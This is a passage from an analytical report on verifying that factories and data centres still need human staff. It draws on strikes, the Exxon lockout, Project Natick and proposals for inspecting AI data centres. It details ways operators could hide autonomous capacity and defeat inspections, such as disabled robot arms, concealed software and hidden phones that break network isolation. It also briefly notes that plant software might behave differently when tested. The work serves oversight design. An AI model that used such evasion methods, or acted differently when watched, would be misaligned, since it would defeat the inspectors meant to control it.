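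The queue of ships at sea does not measure the strike's effect alone, because other things lengthened it too. The queue was usually six or seven ships. It was 13 on the strike's first full day, and the port blamed most of the increase on a storm the weekend before. It later reached about 25. Pilots in Belgium were also working slowly that week, and activists blockaded two of the four terminals on 10 October, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *Rotterdam Port strike suspended* (2025).

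The strike is still strong evidence that the terminals need people to lash containers. If they had owned a machine for the job, they would have had every reason to use it. The evidence that they need these particular 700 people is weaker. Dutch News' *Dock workers end their strike at Rotterdam port, pay deal agreed* (2025) states that only trained dock workers can do the work, but part of that restriction comes from an agreement. In an earlier case, *Employers of seafarers must comply with new Dockers' Clause*, Rotterdam District Court held that employers may not tell the crews of smaller container ships to lash when dock workers are available. Those crews could presumably do some of the work.

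The strike also can't show how many lashers the port needs. On the Friday, the union sent an emergency team to release nine refrigerated containers of fresh fish, so a few people can move a small amount of cargo. Full output probably takes hundreds, but the strike showed only what happens with almost none.

No one learned how long the cranes and driverless vehicles can run without their technicians, because the technicians stayed and the machines had little to do at the quay for nearly five days. A test would have required the technicians to leave while the lashers kept working.

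### The people a court keeps inside a chip plant

Machines also do most of the carrying in a modern chip factory. Overhead vehicles move wafers, the silicon discs that become chips, between machines. Much of the staff's work is keeping those machines running.

On 8 July 2024, a union at the South Korean company Samsung Electronics, the world's largest maker of memory chips, began a strike that lasted about four weeks. By the union's count, about 6,500 people took part at the start, roughly 5% of Samsung's employees in South Korea. The union claimed the strike was slowing production, while Samsung reported no disruption. The union needed to show it could hurt the company and Samsung needed to reassure customers, so neither claim is good evidence without production data. Even if Samsung was right, its plants kept running with most employees still at work.

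In May 2026 Samsung faced a much larger walkout, which its unions planned to start on 21 May and continue for 18 days. *Court limits Samsung strike over semiconductor risks* (Song, 2026) reports that more than 30,000 workers were expected to join. Union leaders spoke of about 50,000, according to The Korea Herald's *Samsung wins partial injunction against unions ahead of strike*.

South Korean law requires maintenance work to continue during a strike if stopping it would damage equipment or materials. On 18 May the Suwon District Court accepted Samsung's argument that this covers loading new wafers and managing their flow through the factory. It ordered the unions not to interfere with such work, which was to continue with the same staff, hours and capacity as before. It also required the people who run the safety systems to stay. Song puts the total required to stay at about 7,000. A union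 that disobeyed would owe Samsung 100 million won (about $72,000) a day.

The order would have made the strike a weak test of whether the plants need people, because it required the workers whose absence would do the most damage to stay on the job. If output had held up, those 7,000 workers might have been the reason. The figure is also a poor guide to the smallest staff the plants need, since the court ordered normal staffing for those jobs without asking whether fewer people could do them.

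Still, a case like this produces useful evidence, because both sides know the plant and the union has reason to dispute the company's claims. The company wants the court to find that many jobs are essential, so that fewer people can strike, while the union wants a short list. A regulator enforcing an autonomy limit would usually hear only from people who gain by exaggerating the need for staff, since the workers would be defending their jobs and the operator its licence. Court files from before such a limit would include a well-informed party arguing that the plant needs fewer people.

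Lists of essential work can also change quickly. In October 2026 a court ruled that nine processes, up from three, must keep running during labour disputes at Samsung Biologics, a sister company that makes drugs (Kim, 2026, *Court curbs Samsung Biologics union's second strike, expanding ban to 9 processes*). The number of processes the factory needs is unlikely to have tripled, so an inspector who borrowed such a list would need to know what the company had asked for and what the judge had thought worth protecting.

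The best-known figures for the damage a strike at Samsung could do are forecasts. Thubron's *Samsung avoids worst-case strike scenario as court restricts union action* reports a warning from South Korea's prime minister, Kim Min-seok, that halting chip production for a day could cost up to 1 trillion won, and that the wider damage could reach 100 trillion won if the wafers already in the factory were ruined. His government was trying to prevent the strike, so it had a reason to emphasise the worst case. Samsung had a wage deal by early June, and Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026) reports that about 18,000 members left the largest union over the deal's terms.

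Deliveries could also fall for reasons unrelated to the machines. Reuters' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026) cites local reports that some customers might refuse chips made during a strike because they could not be sure of the quality. An inspector who looked only at shipments would then overestimate how much the plant needed its workers.

Finished output can mislead in the other direction. A wafer takes months to pass through the factory. Suppose it takes 90 days, and a strike stops people from loading new wafers while everything else carries on. Finished chips would come out at the normal rate for 90 days and then stop. To detect the effect of an 18-day strike while it was happening, the inspector would need to count wafers going in, because output would not fall until 72 days after the strike ended.

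### A refinery run by its managers

On 1 May 2021 Exxon locked 650 workers out of its refinery in Beaumont, Texas, and the lubricants plant next door. The refinery could process about 369,000 barrels of oil a day. Managers, supervisors, engineers and temporary workers, some from elsewhere in the company, kept it running throughout the ten-month lockout.

The lockout isn't evidence that the refinery could run without people, because people ran it throughout. Whether it shows that the refinery needs fewer people depends on how many replacements worked each shift. If 650 people left and 650 others took over their jobs, the lockout doesn't show how many the refinery needs. If only 300 came in, the refinery managed with 350 fewer people for ten months, and an inspector could lower the estimate of its minimum staff accordingly. Gate records would settle the question if they also showed the hours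 each person worked, since replacements often work long shifts.

The reports of output are also imprecise. *ExxonMobil Extinguishes Small Fire at Beaumont Refinery* (Seba, 2021) reports that in August 2021, after a small fire near a disused tank, Exxon said it was continuing to meet its contractual commitments. A refinery can do that while running at a reduced rate, drawing on its tanks or buying fuel from a competitor. In June the company had reported an "operation upset", according to The Militant, a socialist newspaper that sympathised with the workers. Refineries have fires and upsets in ordinary years too, so these would suggest strain only if they became more frequent during the lockout.

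Exxon paid about $30 million to keep employees on standby for four months after the previous round of contract talks dragged on in 2015, its lawyer told a labour board hearing, according to FX Empire's *Exxon tells U.S. labor board refinery lockout did not target union*. She said the company did not want to do this again, and gave the cost as one reason for the lockout. Because a trained reserve of this kind is expensive, an inspector checking whether a company can replace its workforce could look for the cost in its accounts.

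Workers have less hold over an owner who can replace them, even when the replacements are also people. The Beaumont refinery clearly needed people to run it, but its regular workers could not stop it. The outcomes of the two disputes fit this pattern. The Rotterdam lashers won pay rises of between 17 and 20% over three years, including compensation for inflation. The Beaumont workers accepted Exxon's contract by 214 votes to 133, and it gave the company control of all job assignments, a quarter of which had previously been made by seniority, according to Inspectioneering's *Texas Oil Refinery Workers Ratify Exxon Labor Contract Offer* (2022). A limit meant to preserve workers' hold would have to account for how easily an owner can replace them, as well as whether the plant needs people.

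### Two years on the seabed

Microsoft's Project Natick deliberately ran a small data centre with no one inside. On 1 June 2018 the company lowered a steel cylinder about 12 metres long onto the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, and raised it on 9 July 2020. The cylinder held 12 racks of ordinary servers in dry nitrogen, cooled by the sea. For comparison, Microsoft ran 135 servers in a normal data centre on land.

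DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* counts 855 servers in the vessel, while Microsoft gives 864. On DCD's figures, the results were:

| | Under the sea | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 855 | 135 |
| Failed in about 25 months | 6 | 8 |
| Share that failed | 0.7% | 5.9% |

The servers on land failed about eight times as often. Because there were so few failures, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 24, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference.

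Microsoft suspected that the sealed servers did better partly because nitrogen corrodes parts less than oxygen does, and partly because nobody was there to bump into the equipment. The seabed also had a steadier temperature. Because all these conditions changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the absence of people. A data centre on land that sent its staff home would avoid accidental knocks but would still have ordinary air.

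Output, measured by the number of working servers, hardly changed for two years. This is by far the best evidence among these events that a facility can run with nobody inside, but the project left out most of the work that people do at a data centre.

A growing population of AI systems would need its data centres repaired, restocked with new computers and expanded, and none of this happened at Microsoft's sealed data centre. Microsoft took failed servers offline and let the others continue. It planned to haul up a vessel about every five years, fill it with new computers and put it back, which takes people, a barge and unusually calm seas. Lowering or raising the vessel took a full day. Expanding the data centre would have meant building and sinking another vessel.

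The vessel also relied on people outside it. Its electricity came from the Orkney grid, and staff ran the servers over a network link. In early 2020 the team learned that the link to the company's network would shut down at the end of May, more than five weeks before the vessel was raised. Ordering equipment for a new link would have taken two or three months, so network engineers built a replacement in software, according to Microsoft. Without them, the servers would have gone offline in their 24th month under water, though no part of the data centre had broken.

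Remote staff are hard to exclude from a test of a data centre because they use the same network that carries its output, so an inspector who cut the cable would stop both. It would be better to block administrators' accounts and leave customers' traffic alone. Natick did not try this, so it shows that a data centre can run for two years without visitors, but not that it can run without people.

If the land servers kept failing at the same rate and nobody replaced any, half of them would still be working after about 24 years. Real hardware would wear out sooner, but the calculation suggests that, over a couple of years, a data centre probably needs people less urgently for its servers than for its cooling, power supply and network, which Natick simplified or left to others.

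Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that the project was over. Noelle Walsh, who ran its data centre division, told DCD that the project had worked but she was not building undersea data centres anywhere. When DCD asked whether robots could run Microsoft's data centres instead of people, she replied that the company was "very cognizant that we need people" and that she did not want staff to worry about their jobs. An inspector should be careful with statements like this, because a company may say it needs people partly to reassure its staff.

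China has since put a much larger version into commercial use. *World's 1st wind-powered underwater data center in China* (Canakci, 2026) reports that the Lingang data centre, in sealed pods about 10 kilometres off Shanghai, began full operation in May 2026 with a capacity of 24 megawatts. That is 100 times Natick's power consumption. It holds nearly 2,000 servers, including clusters of the chips used to train AI models. Replacing broken parts under water is difficult, so the operators rely on sealed modules and remote monitoring, according to Antena 3's *China a activat primul centru de date subacvatic din lume*. Lingang's failure records could be more useful to a regulator than Natick's, because AI servers use far more power than the ordinary servers in Natick. But regulators will learn little about wear from them until the pods have been under water for several years.

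### How long a withdrawal must last

A staff withdrawal can show whether a facility needs people only once the withdrawal has outlasted the buffers that keep the facility going. In these events, the buffers included a full yard, half-made wafers and, in effect, recently overhauled machines.

Once the buffer runs out, the inspector has to wait until the facility needs help. If M is the average time between needs for help, waiting about 3M gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one, as in a ship's trial. With a buffer that lasts B hours, the test should last about B + 3M hours. A machine shop that loads 16 hours of metal and needs help once a day would need an 88-hour test.

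The same formula applies to the Natick trial, in which nobody opened the vessel for 25 months. A facility that needed a visit every eight months on average would have about a 5% chance of going that long without one. The trial is therefore good evidence that the vessel needed visits less often than every eight months, but not that it needed them less often than every two years. Testing several vessels at once would have given stronger evidence in the same time.

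Maintenance is less random than this. Refineries shut down their main units for scheduled overhauls every few years, and a manager can usually postpone one. Ten months without the regular staff could therefore pass with little sign of decay, especially if Exxon had recently overhauled the units or put off routine work. The breakdowns would come later, when the old staff were back and might get the blame.

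These are rough estimates of how long each event would have had to last to reveal decay:

| Event | Actual or planned length | What would hide the decay | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, quay | under 5 days | almost nothing | a few hours |
| Rotterdam, gate | under 5 days | containers already in the yard | one or two weeks |
| Samsung, 2026 | 18 days, planned | wafers already in process | about three months |
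| Beaumont | 10 months | overhauls the owner can postpone | several years |
| Natick | 25 months | new hardware and spare servers | more than five years |

The estimates for Samsung and Beaumont assume that the essential staff leave and are not replaced. In practice, the law or the owner would probably prevent that.

### Which withdrawals last

Strikes and lockouts give a biased sample of what happens when staff leave, because the damage they do affects how long they last. The Rotterdam strike stopped one of the world's busiest ports, and a court suspended it within five days. The Beaumont lockout had much less effect on output and ran for ten months. If courts and governments tend to end the most harmful stoppages first, the long ones will mostly come from places that had found a way to cope. An inspector who studied only long strikes would underestimate how much facilities need their workers.

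The timing of stoppages also biases the evidence. Unions prefer to strike when a stoppage costs the employer most, as at Samsung, where a global shortage of memory chips had pushed up profits. Employers prefer to lock workers out when lost output costs them less. Exxon lost $22.4 billion in 2020, when the pandemic cut demand for fuel, and it cited the refinery's losses as a reason for the lockout. Lost sales during a strike will therefore tend to overstate what a plant's workers contribute, while lost sales during a lockout will tend to understate it.

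An employer may also shut a plant that could have kept running, either to put pressure on a union or because running with fewer people would be legal but too risky. An inspector should find out who gave the order, when, and what the machines were doing at the time. A stoppage is evidence that the plant needs staff if a line ran out of parts at 3 am, but not if a manager shut the line down with its hoppers full at the end of the last normal shift.

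Strikes also tend to remove the wrong people for this purpose, because those who walk out mostly operate, lift, load and repair, while managers and software engineers are more likely to stay. If the plant keeps running, an inspector can't tell whether a machine or a manager did the work. To find out, the inspector would have to track particular tasks through the dispute, for example by checking whether the control system recorded a person's login each time a furnace was loaded. If people always did a task by hand before the strike, and it was still done during the strike without anyone logging in, the inspector would have reason to visit.

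## Which tests could find hidden autonomous capacity, and what access they need

Some of the tools in the earlier cases could find hidden autonomous capacity, though nobody designed them to. The table compares the tools against three ways of hiding that capacity: switching off machines or software, paying staff who have nothing necessary to do, and falsely claiming that people elsewhere run the plant. "If used" means that the tool works only if the operator sometimes uses the hidden capacity.

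| Tool and case | What the inspector sees | Switched-off capacity | Idle staff | False claim of remote staff | Real or imposed dependence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test of a sample (car approval) | What a machine does when its operator stops responding | no | no | no | no |
| Varied tests and measurement in use (Volkswagen) | Behaviour outside the expected test | if used | yes | no | partly |
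| Unattended trial (ships) | Output and human interventions over some hours | no | yes, unless an interlock stops the line | only with remote links cut | no |
| Trials with smaller crews (reactors) | The task a smaller crew fails at | no | yes | no | partly |
| Resident inspectors (reactors) | Ordinary days and nights over months | if used | yes | partly | partly |
| Surprise visit with the plant's drawings (uranium enrichment) | Machines and layout | machines, but not software | no | no | yes, if a necessary machine is missing |
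| Surprise audit of records (medical devices) | Purchases, payroll and stock | often, for machines | if hired for the visit | partly | partly |
| Strike or lockout | Output without some of the workers | if used | yes | no | no |

Most of the tools reveal idle staff, but only the surprise visit and the records audit can find a machine the operator never turns on, because they examine the plant's equipment as well as its operations. No tool in the table reliably finds disabled software.

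### Two plants with the same output curve

Suppose a law counts a plant as human-dependent if its output falls below half of normal within 48 hours of the last person leaving. Two plants each declare 40 people a shift. Each processes 600 metal parts an hour, and its machines hold 14,400 loaded parts, enough for 24 hours. At Plant A, people load the parts by hand, and no robot on the site could do it. People also load the parts at Plant B, but it has disabled five robot arms that could take over.

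An inspector first sends everyone home for 12 hours. Both plants run at full output, because they use only half of the loaded parts. The inspector then repeats the test for 48 hours, and both plants run at full output for 24 hours and stop. Both count as human-dependent under the law. Their output is identical at every hour, so nobody could tell from it which plant has the arms.

An equipment inventory would be the most direct way to tell them apart. If an arm takes 30 seconds to load a part, it loads 120 an hour, so five arms could keep Plant B at full output, and at least three would be needed to stay above the legal threshold. The inspector needs to know whether the plant has at least three machines that can lift a part and put it in place, including arms that do other work but could load parts with a new gripper.

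Plant B's control software probably contains a loading program, or a log entry from when somebody disabled or deleted one. Finding either would be strong evidence of hidden autonomous capacity, but finding neither would be much weaker evidence of its absence, since the operator could keep the program on another computer and reinstall it in an hour.

It is harder to remove evidence from purchase and maintenance records. Buying and installing five robot arms leaves records, and so does the servicing they need if the operator wants them to work one day. An operator that pays for annual maintenance on machines it calls scrap needs to explain why.

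The inspector could also order the operator to keep the plant running without its staff by any means it can find. An honest operator at Plant B would switch on the arms, while Plant A would still stop. But if Plant B's operator succeeded, it would lose its arms and perhaps its licence, so it would probably make a few token attempts and let the plant stop. The inspector would struggle to prove that it could have tried harder.

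To see how much each check is worth, suppose the inspector starts out thinking that a plant is equally likely to be like A or like B. The chances of missing the arms in this table are guesses:

| Check | Chance of missing Plant B's arms | Probability of a plant like B after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 48-hour withdrawal | 100% | 50% |
| Equipment inventory | 20% | 17% |
| Software and change logs | 50% | 9% |
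| Order to keep running | 90% | 8% |

Each row adds its check to those above it. The staff withdrawal is by far the most disruptive check, but it does not change the inspector's assessment. The calculation assumes that the checks fail independently, but a careful operator would try to make them fail together. If the arms, the program and the invoices were all in another company's warehouse, the inspector could miss all three.

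Outside engineers would try harder than the operator to run the plant without its staff. The regulator could give a team from another company two weeks at the plant and pay it a large bonus for keeping output above half of normal without the staff. At Plant B the team would probably find the arms and get them working. At Plant A it would fail, but it could estimate what it would need to succeed. This would also help work out how to replace Plant A's workers, so the team's report should go to the regulator and not to the owner.

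Penalties could also encourage operators to be honest. The regulator could promise that an operator who reveals its hidden arms during the test will only have to remove them, while one caught later will pay a large fine. If Plant B's operator values the arms at €10 million and expects a 20% chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed €50 million to deter it. That could work on a company that wants to save wages, but it would have little effect on a government preparing for war.

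### Invented jobs

An operator could also create work for people. Suppose a third plant, Plant C, removes the conveyor between two machines and hires ten people to carry parts across the gap. The plant would stop without them, and nothing in the building could replace them that day. The inspector would be right to call this real dependence, but the operator could end it by putting the conveyor back.

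The regulator could deal with this by asking how long each plant would take to start running without its people. Plant B might need an hour to switch on its arms, and Plant C a week to reinstall its conveyor. Plant A might need five months, if new arms take three months to arrive and two to install. A law could count a job towards human dependence only if abolishing it would take at least, say, four months. Plant A would then pass and Plants B and C would fail, and an inspector who visited every three months would have a fair chance of catching Plant A mid-conversion.

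A minimum conversion time protects work that machines could do more cheaply, as any effective autonomy limit does, and some people will object that this work is pointless. But it gives the operator no reason to create a gap on purpose so that people have to carry parts across it, which would be more wasteful.

### What proposals for AI agreements would check

Several groups have proposed ways for countries to check one another's compliance with a future AI agreement. Most of the proposals involve inspecting data centres, so they are the closest existing plans to an inspection of highly automated facilities. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts ten methods into those a country can use alone, those that need the other country to grant access, and those that need special hardware. Much of the work focuses on chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier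 AI* (2025) explains that advanced AI needs a great deal of computing power, so inspectors can monitor it by monitoring the hardware.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider three things a country might want to verify: where the chips are, whether a known data centre is secretly training a large AI model, and whether tests of a model are genuine. Inspectors could start on the first with existing technology, by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. Most of the other methods need years of research, but Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. None of the three goals concerns the staff a data centre needs.

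One of their methods, compute accounting, could help with factories. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, inspectors check it, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. Inspectors could account for robot hours in the same way, but they would have to work out what the whole fleet could do if the operator reorganised it, rather than only count its spare hours. Suppose a plant like A has eight arms that can both weld and load. Welding takes up 180 of their 192 hours a day, and loading every part would take another 120. Only 12 hours are spare, but if the workers left, the operator could weld fewer parts and use the freed hours for loading. Full output needs 300 arm-hours a day, so the arms could sustain 64% of it on their own, which is above the threshold.

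Baker, a researcher at RAND, and his co-authors describe six separate ways of verifying large-scale AI use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call these layers:

1. security features inside the chips
2. devices that intercept data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure things like power use
4. programmes that protect whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
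6. national intelligence

The working paper, which had not been through formal peer review, predicts that a government could get round the first three until much more research is done. The other three could start sooner, though it is unclear how well they would work. Staff matter in this scheme because they know what the data centre is doing. The scheme aims to verify rules about models, data and code, which a data centre could satisfy with or without people in the building.

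The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. Its draft treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would put every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into a declared facility. Countries would update a register of the clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors might have to be able to reach each cluster within 12 hours of landing at an international airport.

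The articles on training limits and on collecting the chips do not require a data centre to depend on its staff, but they do count broken and surplus chips as working until officials certify their destruction. This rule would suit Plant B well. It would work like the IAEA's rule on essential enrichment equipment, and the five disabled arms would count as working.

Of these proposals, only *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes a deal between the United States and China, limits robots directly. The AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation rather than a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the text, the two countries would locate about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres. Each side could send auditors to the other's sites. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a LessWrong review, quotes the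 provisions on robots. Industry that uses AI would have to stay in monitored special economic zones, and the United States could have 80 million robots in 2032. The reviewer expects important disputes over what counts as a robot.

Plan A limits how many robots exist, but a factory inside a zone could run without any staff. The plan does not seem intended to keep factories dependent on workers. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans in the scenario are in paid work by the mid-2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that control would instead come from the chips, which would eventually have software that lets either of two governments halt them at any time. This imposes dependence on the two governments, and inspectors would have to check that the halt works. That is easier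 to prove than a need for staff because a working halt can be demonstrated.

Fleets of robots outside fixed sites would be harder to inspect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that detailed rules on mobile devices in sensitive areas such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Robots that leave a factory would be closer to mobile devices than to data centres.

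### Seven powers for an inspector

The widest access in these proposals comes from *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians*, which would station American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. They could walk round the site, question employees and read internal messages, work logs and code, but they could not change anything. An inspector at Plants A and B would need somewhat different powers:

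1. **Entry without notice**, at any hour, to the plant and to every other building the operator uses. Twelve hours' travel is acceptable for a data centre, since nobody can hide thousands of chips in that time. Five arms fit on a lorry. A second team should enter any remote control room at the same moment.

2. **The choice of who leaves, and for how long.** If the operator chose, it would send home the people whose absence does the most damage. The inspector should also be able to remove managers and software engineers, who usually stay during strikes. Halving the crew each time would find the smallest workable staff in about six trials, where removing one person at a time might take 40. At a plant with 24 hours of loaded parts, each trial would last more than a day, so the inspector should also be able to start with the machines nearly empty.

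3. **Control of remote links.** The inspector needs to cut them during some trials and leave them open in others. If output falls only when the link is cut, then somebody or something outside is doing necessary work, and the team in the control room can find out which by asking the people there to take their hands off the controls. Cutting every link is difficult. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* examines whether anyone could isolate a data centre well enough to make evasion likely to be caught. At a factory, a mobile phone hidden in a cabinet might be enough to defeat the isolation.

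4. **Gate and payroll records.** A plant with three shifts a day has 1,095 shifts a year, so the records should include some understaffed ones to compare with output. The inspector should get the gate records from equipment that the operator can't secretly alter. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk about data centres, proposes security cameras that show signs of tampering, and door controls that outsiders can check.

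5. **The control software**, including old versions, change logs and anything stored on other computers. The inspector should be able to run a copy away from the plant and see what it does when the simulated staff disappear. Software that runs a plant might itself behave differently when somebody tests it.

6. **Suppliers' records.** Plant B can leave the arms out of its own books, but the company that sold them has a copy of the invoice. Regulators could also track parts that robots need. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* identifies high-precision reducers, a kind of gearbox, as the main limit on making humanoid robots. They currently cap production at about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times present output. Epoch expects the cap to rise, and a plant could load parts with a simpler machine that needs no such gearbox.

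7. **Protected interviews with staff**, without managers in the room, and protection for anyone who comes forward later.

Interviews may be the best way to find disabled software. If ten people know about it and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in any year, the chance that someone reports it is 18% within a year and 64% within five. Baker and colleagues similarly expect the success of whistleblowing to depend on the number of accomplices and their loyalty.

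Whether workers report hidden automation depends partly on the penalty. The arms could take the jobs of Plant B's loaders, so the loaders have good reason to report them if the regulator would only remove the arms and fine the owner. If the regulator would close the plant, they have good reason to keep quiet. Workers who are paid to do nothing will probably keep quiet either way.

### Keeping trade secrets

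An operator could reasonably refuse to let a government official read all its software and emails. The article on inspecting AI companies plays down this concern by arguing that AI companies' secrets already leak so freely that foreign governments can steal them anyway. The argument is weaker for operators of ordinary factories, who mostly fear competitors, because those competitors may not be able to steal their secrets.

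Managed access can reduce how much confidential information the operator has to reveal, because the inspector needs to know much less than the operator does. To tell Plant A from Plant B, the inspector has to learn whether any machine can load a part, but doesn't need the cutting speeds, temperatures or customers' designs. The operator could hide these, or keep them in a separate section of the software, as long as the inspector can check that this section doesn't control anything that moves parts.

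MIRI's draft treaty lets inspectors read training data and code at the site but forbids them to take data or storage devices away, and requires a log of who looked at what. A factory inspector could work under the same rules. An inspector who found something suspicious would have to leave the evidence with the operator, so both sides would need to seal a copy on site.

Another method lets the operator keep its data private unless an inspector has a reason to ask for it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing devices on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. Each device computes a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The hash reveals almost nothing about the content. If an inspector later asks about a particular hour, the operator must hand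 over the original data to a secure facility, which checks that it matches the hash.

At Plant B such records could show that a loading program arrived on a Tuesday night, or that the commands from the remote control room never varied the way human commands do. The records would not show a program that somebody carried in on a memory stick.

A plant could cheat by hiding equipment under covers or in closed boxes. Suppose Plant B may keep 200 crates closed for commercial reasons and has hidden one of its five arms in each of five crates. An inspector who opens ten crates at random has a 23% chance of finding at least one arm, and would have to open about 90 for a 95% chance. It would be better to weigh or X-ray every crate, which takes less time and needn't show the contents in any detail.

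If the program that directs the robots is the operator's most valuable secret, an independent laboratory could read it and tell the regulator only whether it can load parts without people. The operator would have to trust the laboratory to keep the secret. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could also hold back innovation and concentrate power in the hands of whoever runs it, and they limit their own scheme to very large users of computing power. A regulator could similarly inspect only large factories, although a small factory that makes robots may be more important to inspect than a large one that makes food.

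### The cost and danger of sending people home

Plant A loses a day's output in the 48-hour withdrawal because it stops for the second 24 hours. If the test is run once a year, that is about 0.3% of annual production, plus the cost of restarting. Many factories could afford this. In others, material that sets or spoils during the stoppage could ruin the equipment or months of work, as with the half-made wafers at Samsung.

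The inspector could reduce the loss by sending people home just before a planned shutdown, when the plant would soon have stopped anyway. The operator would then know roughly when to expect the test, but an inspector could still check the inventory unannounced.

Some plants are too dangerous to leave empty during a test. A chemical works could keep a small safety crew on site with authority to stop the plant but not to help it produce, and the inspector would record everything the crew did. The test would not show whether the plant could do the crew's safety jobs itself, so the inspector would have to check that with a simulator or the design documents, as reactor regulators do.

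If lawmakers fear an AI system that could run factories without people, a withdrawal test that leaves the AI in charge of an empty factory for two days also creates a small version of what they fear. Ordering the operator to keep the factory running by any means is worse, because it gives the operator permission to practise running without people. The regulator should at least cut the factory's outside links first and keep people at the gate who can turn off the power. Even then, the operator's engineers would learn something from every attempt.

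For most plants, it makes sense to start with the inventory, records and interviews, which are cheaper and safer than a withdrawal test and can distinguish Plant A from Plant B. A withdrawal test is worth its cost when an operator claims to need many more people than the records suggest, because it is best at finding idle staff. If the operator's claim turns out to be true, the regulator could pay for the lost output so that honest firms don't lose money by being tested.

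### Updates after approval

New software can end a plant's need for people, so the regulator could record a hash of the approved version and require the operator to report every change. If the software at the next visit did not match the last reported version, the operator would have broken the law, whatever the new version did.

Reporting every software change would be a heavy burden. A plant that updates its software weekly would report 52 changes a year, most of them unrelated to staffing. The regulator could examine only the changes that affect how the plant moves materials or schedules work, but it would then have to trust the operator's description of the rest, with occasional checks. Software that learns while it runs is a harder problem, because it can acquire a skill without anyone installing an update.

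The regulator could avoid much of this work by basing its approval on the machines a plant lacks. Plant A could install any program and still have nothing that could lift the parts. Inspectors would then need to watch for deliveries of new equipment. Such approval would be weaker at a plant with general-purpose robots, since a robot that sweeps the floor today might be able to load parts next month.
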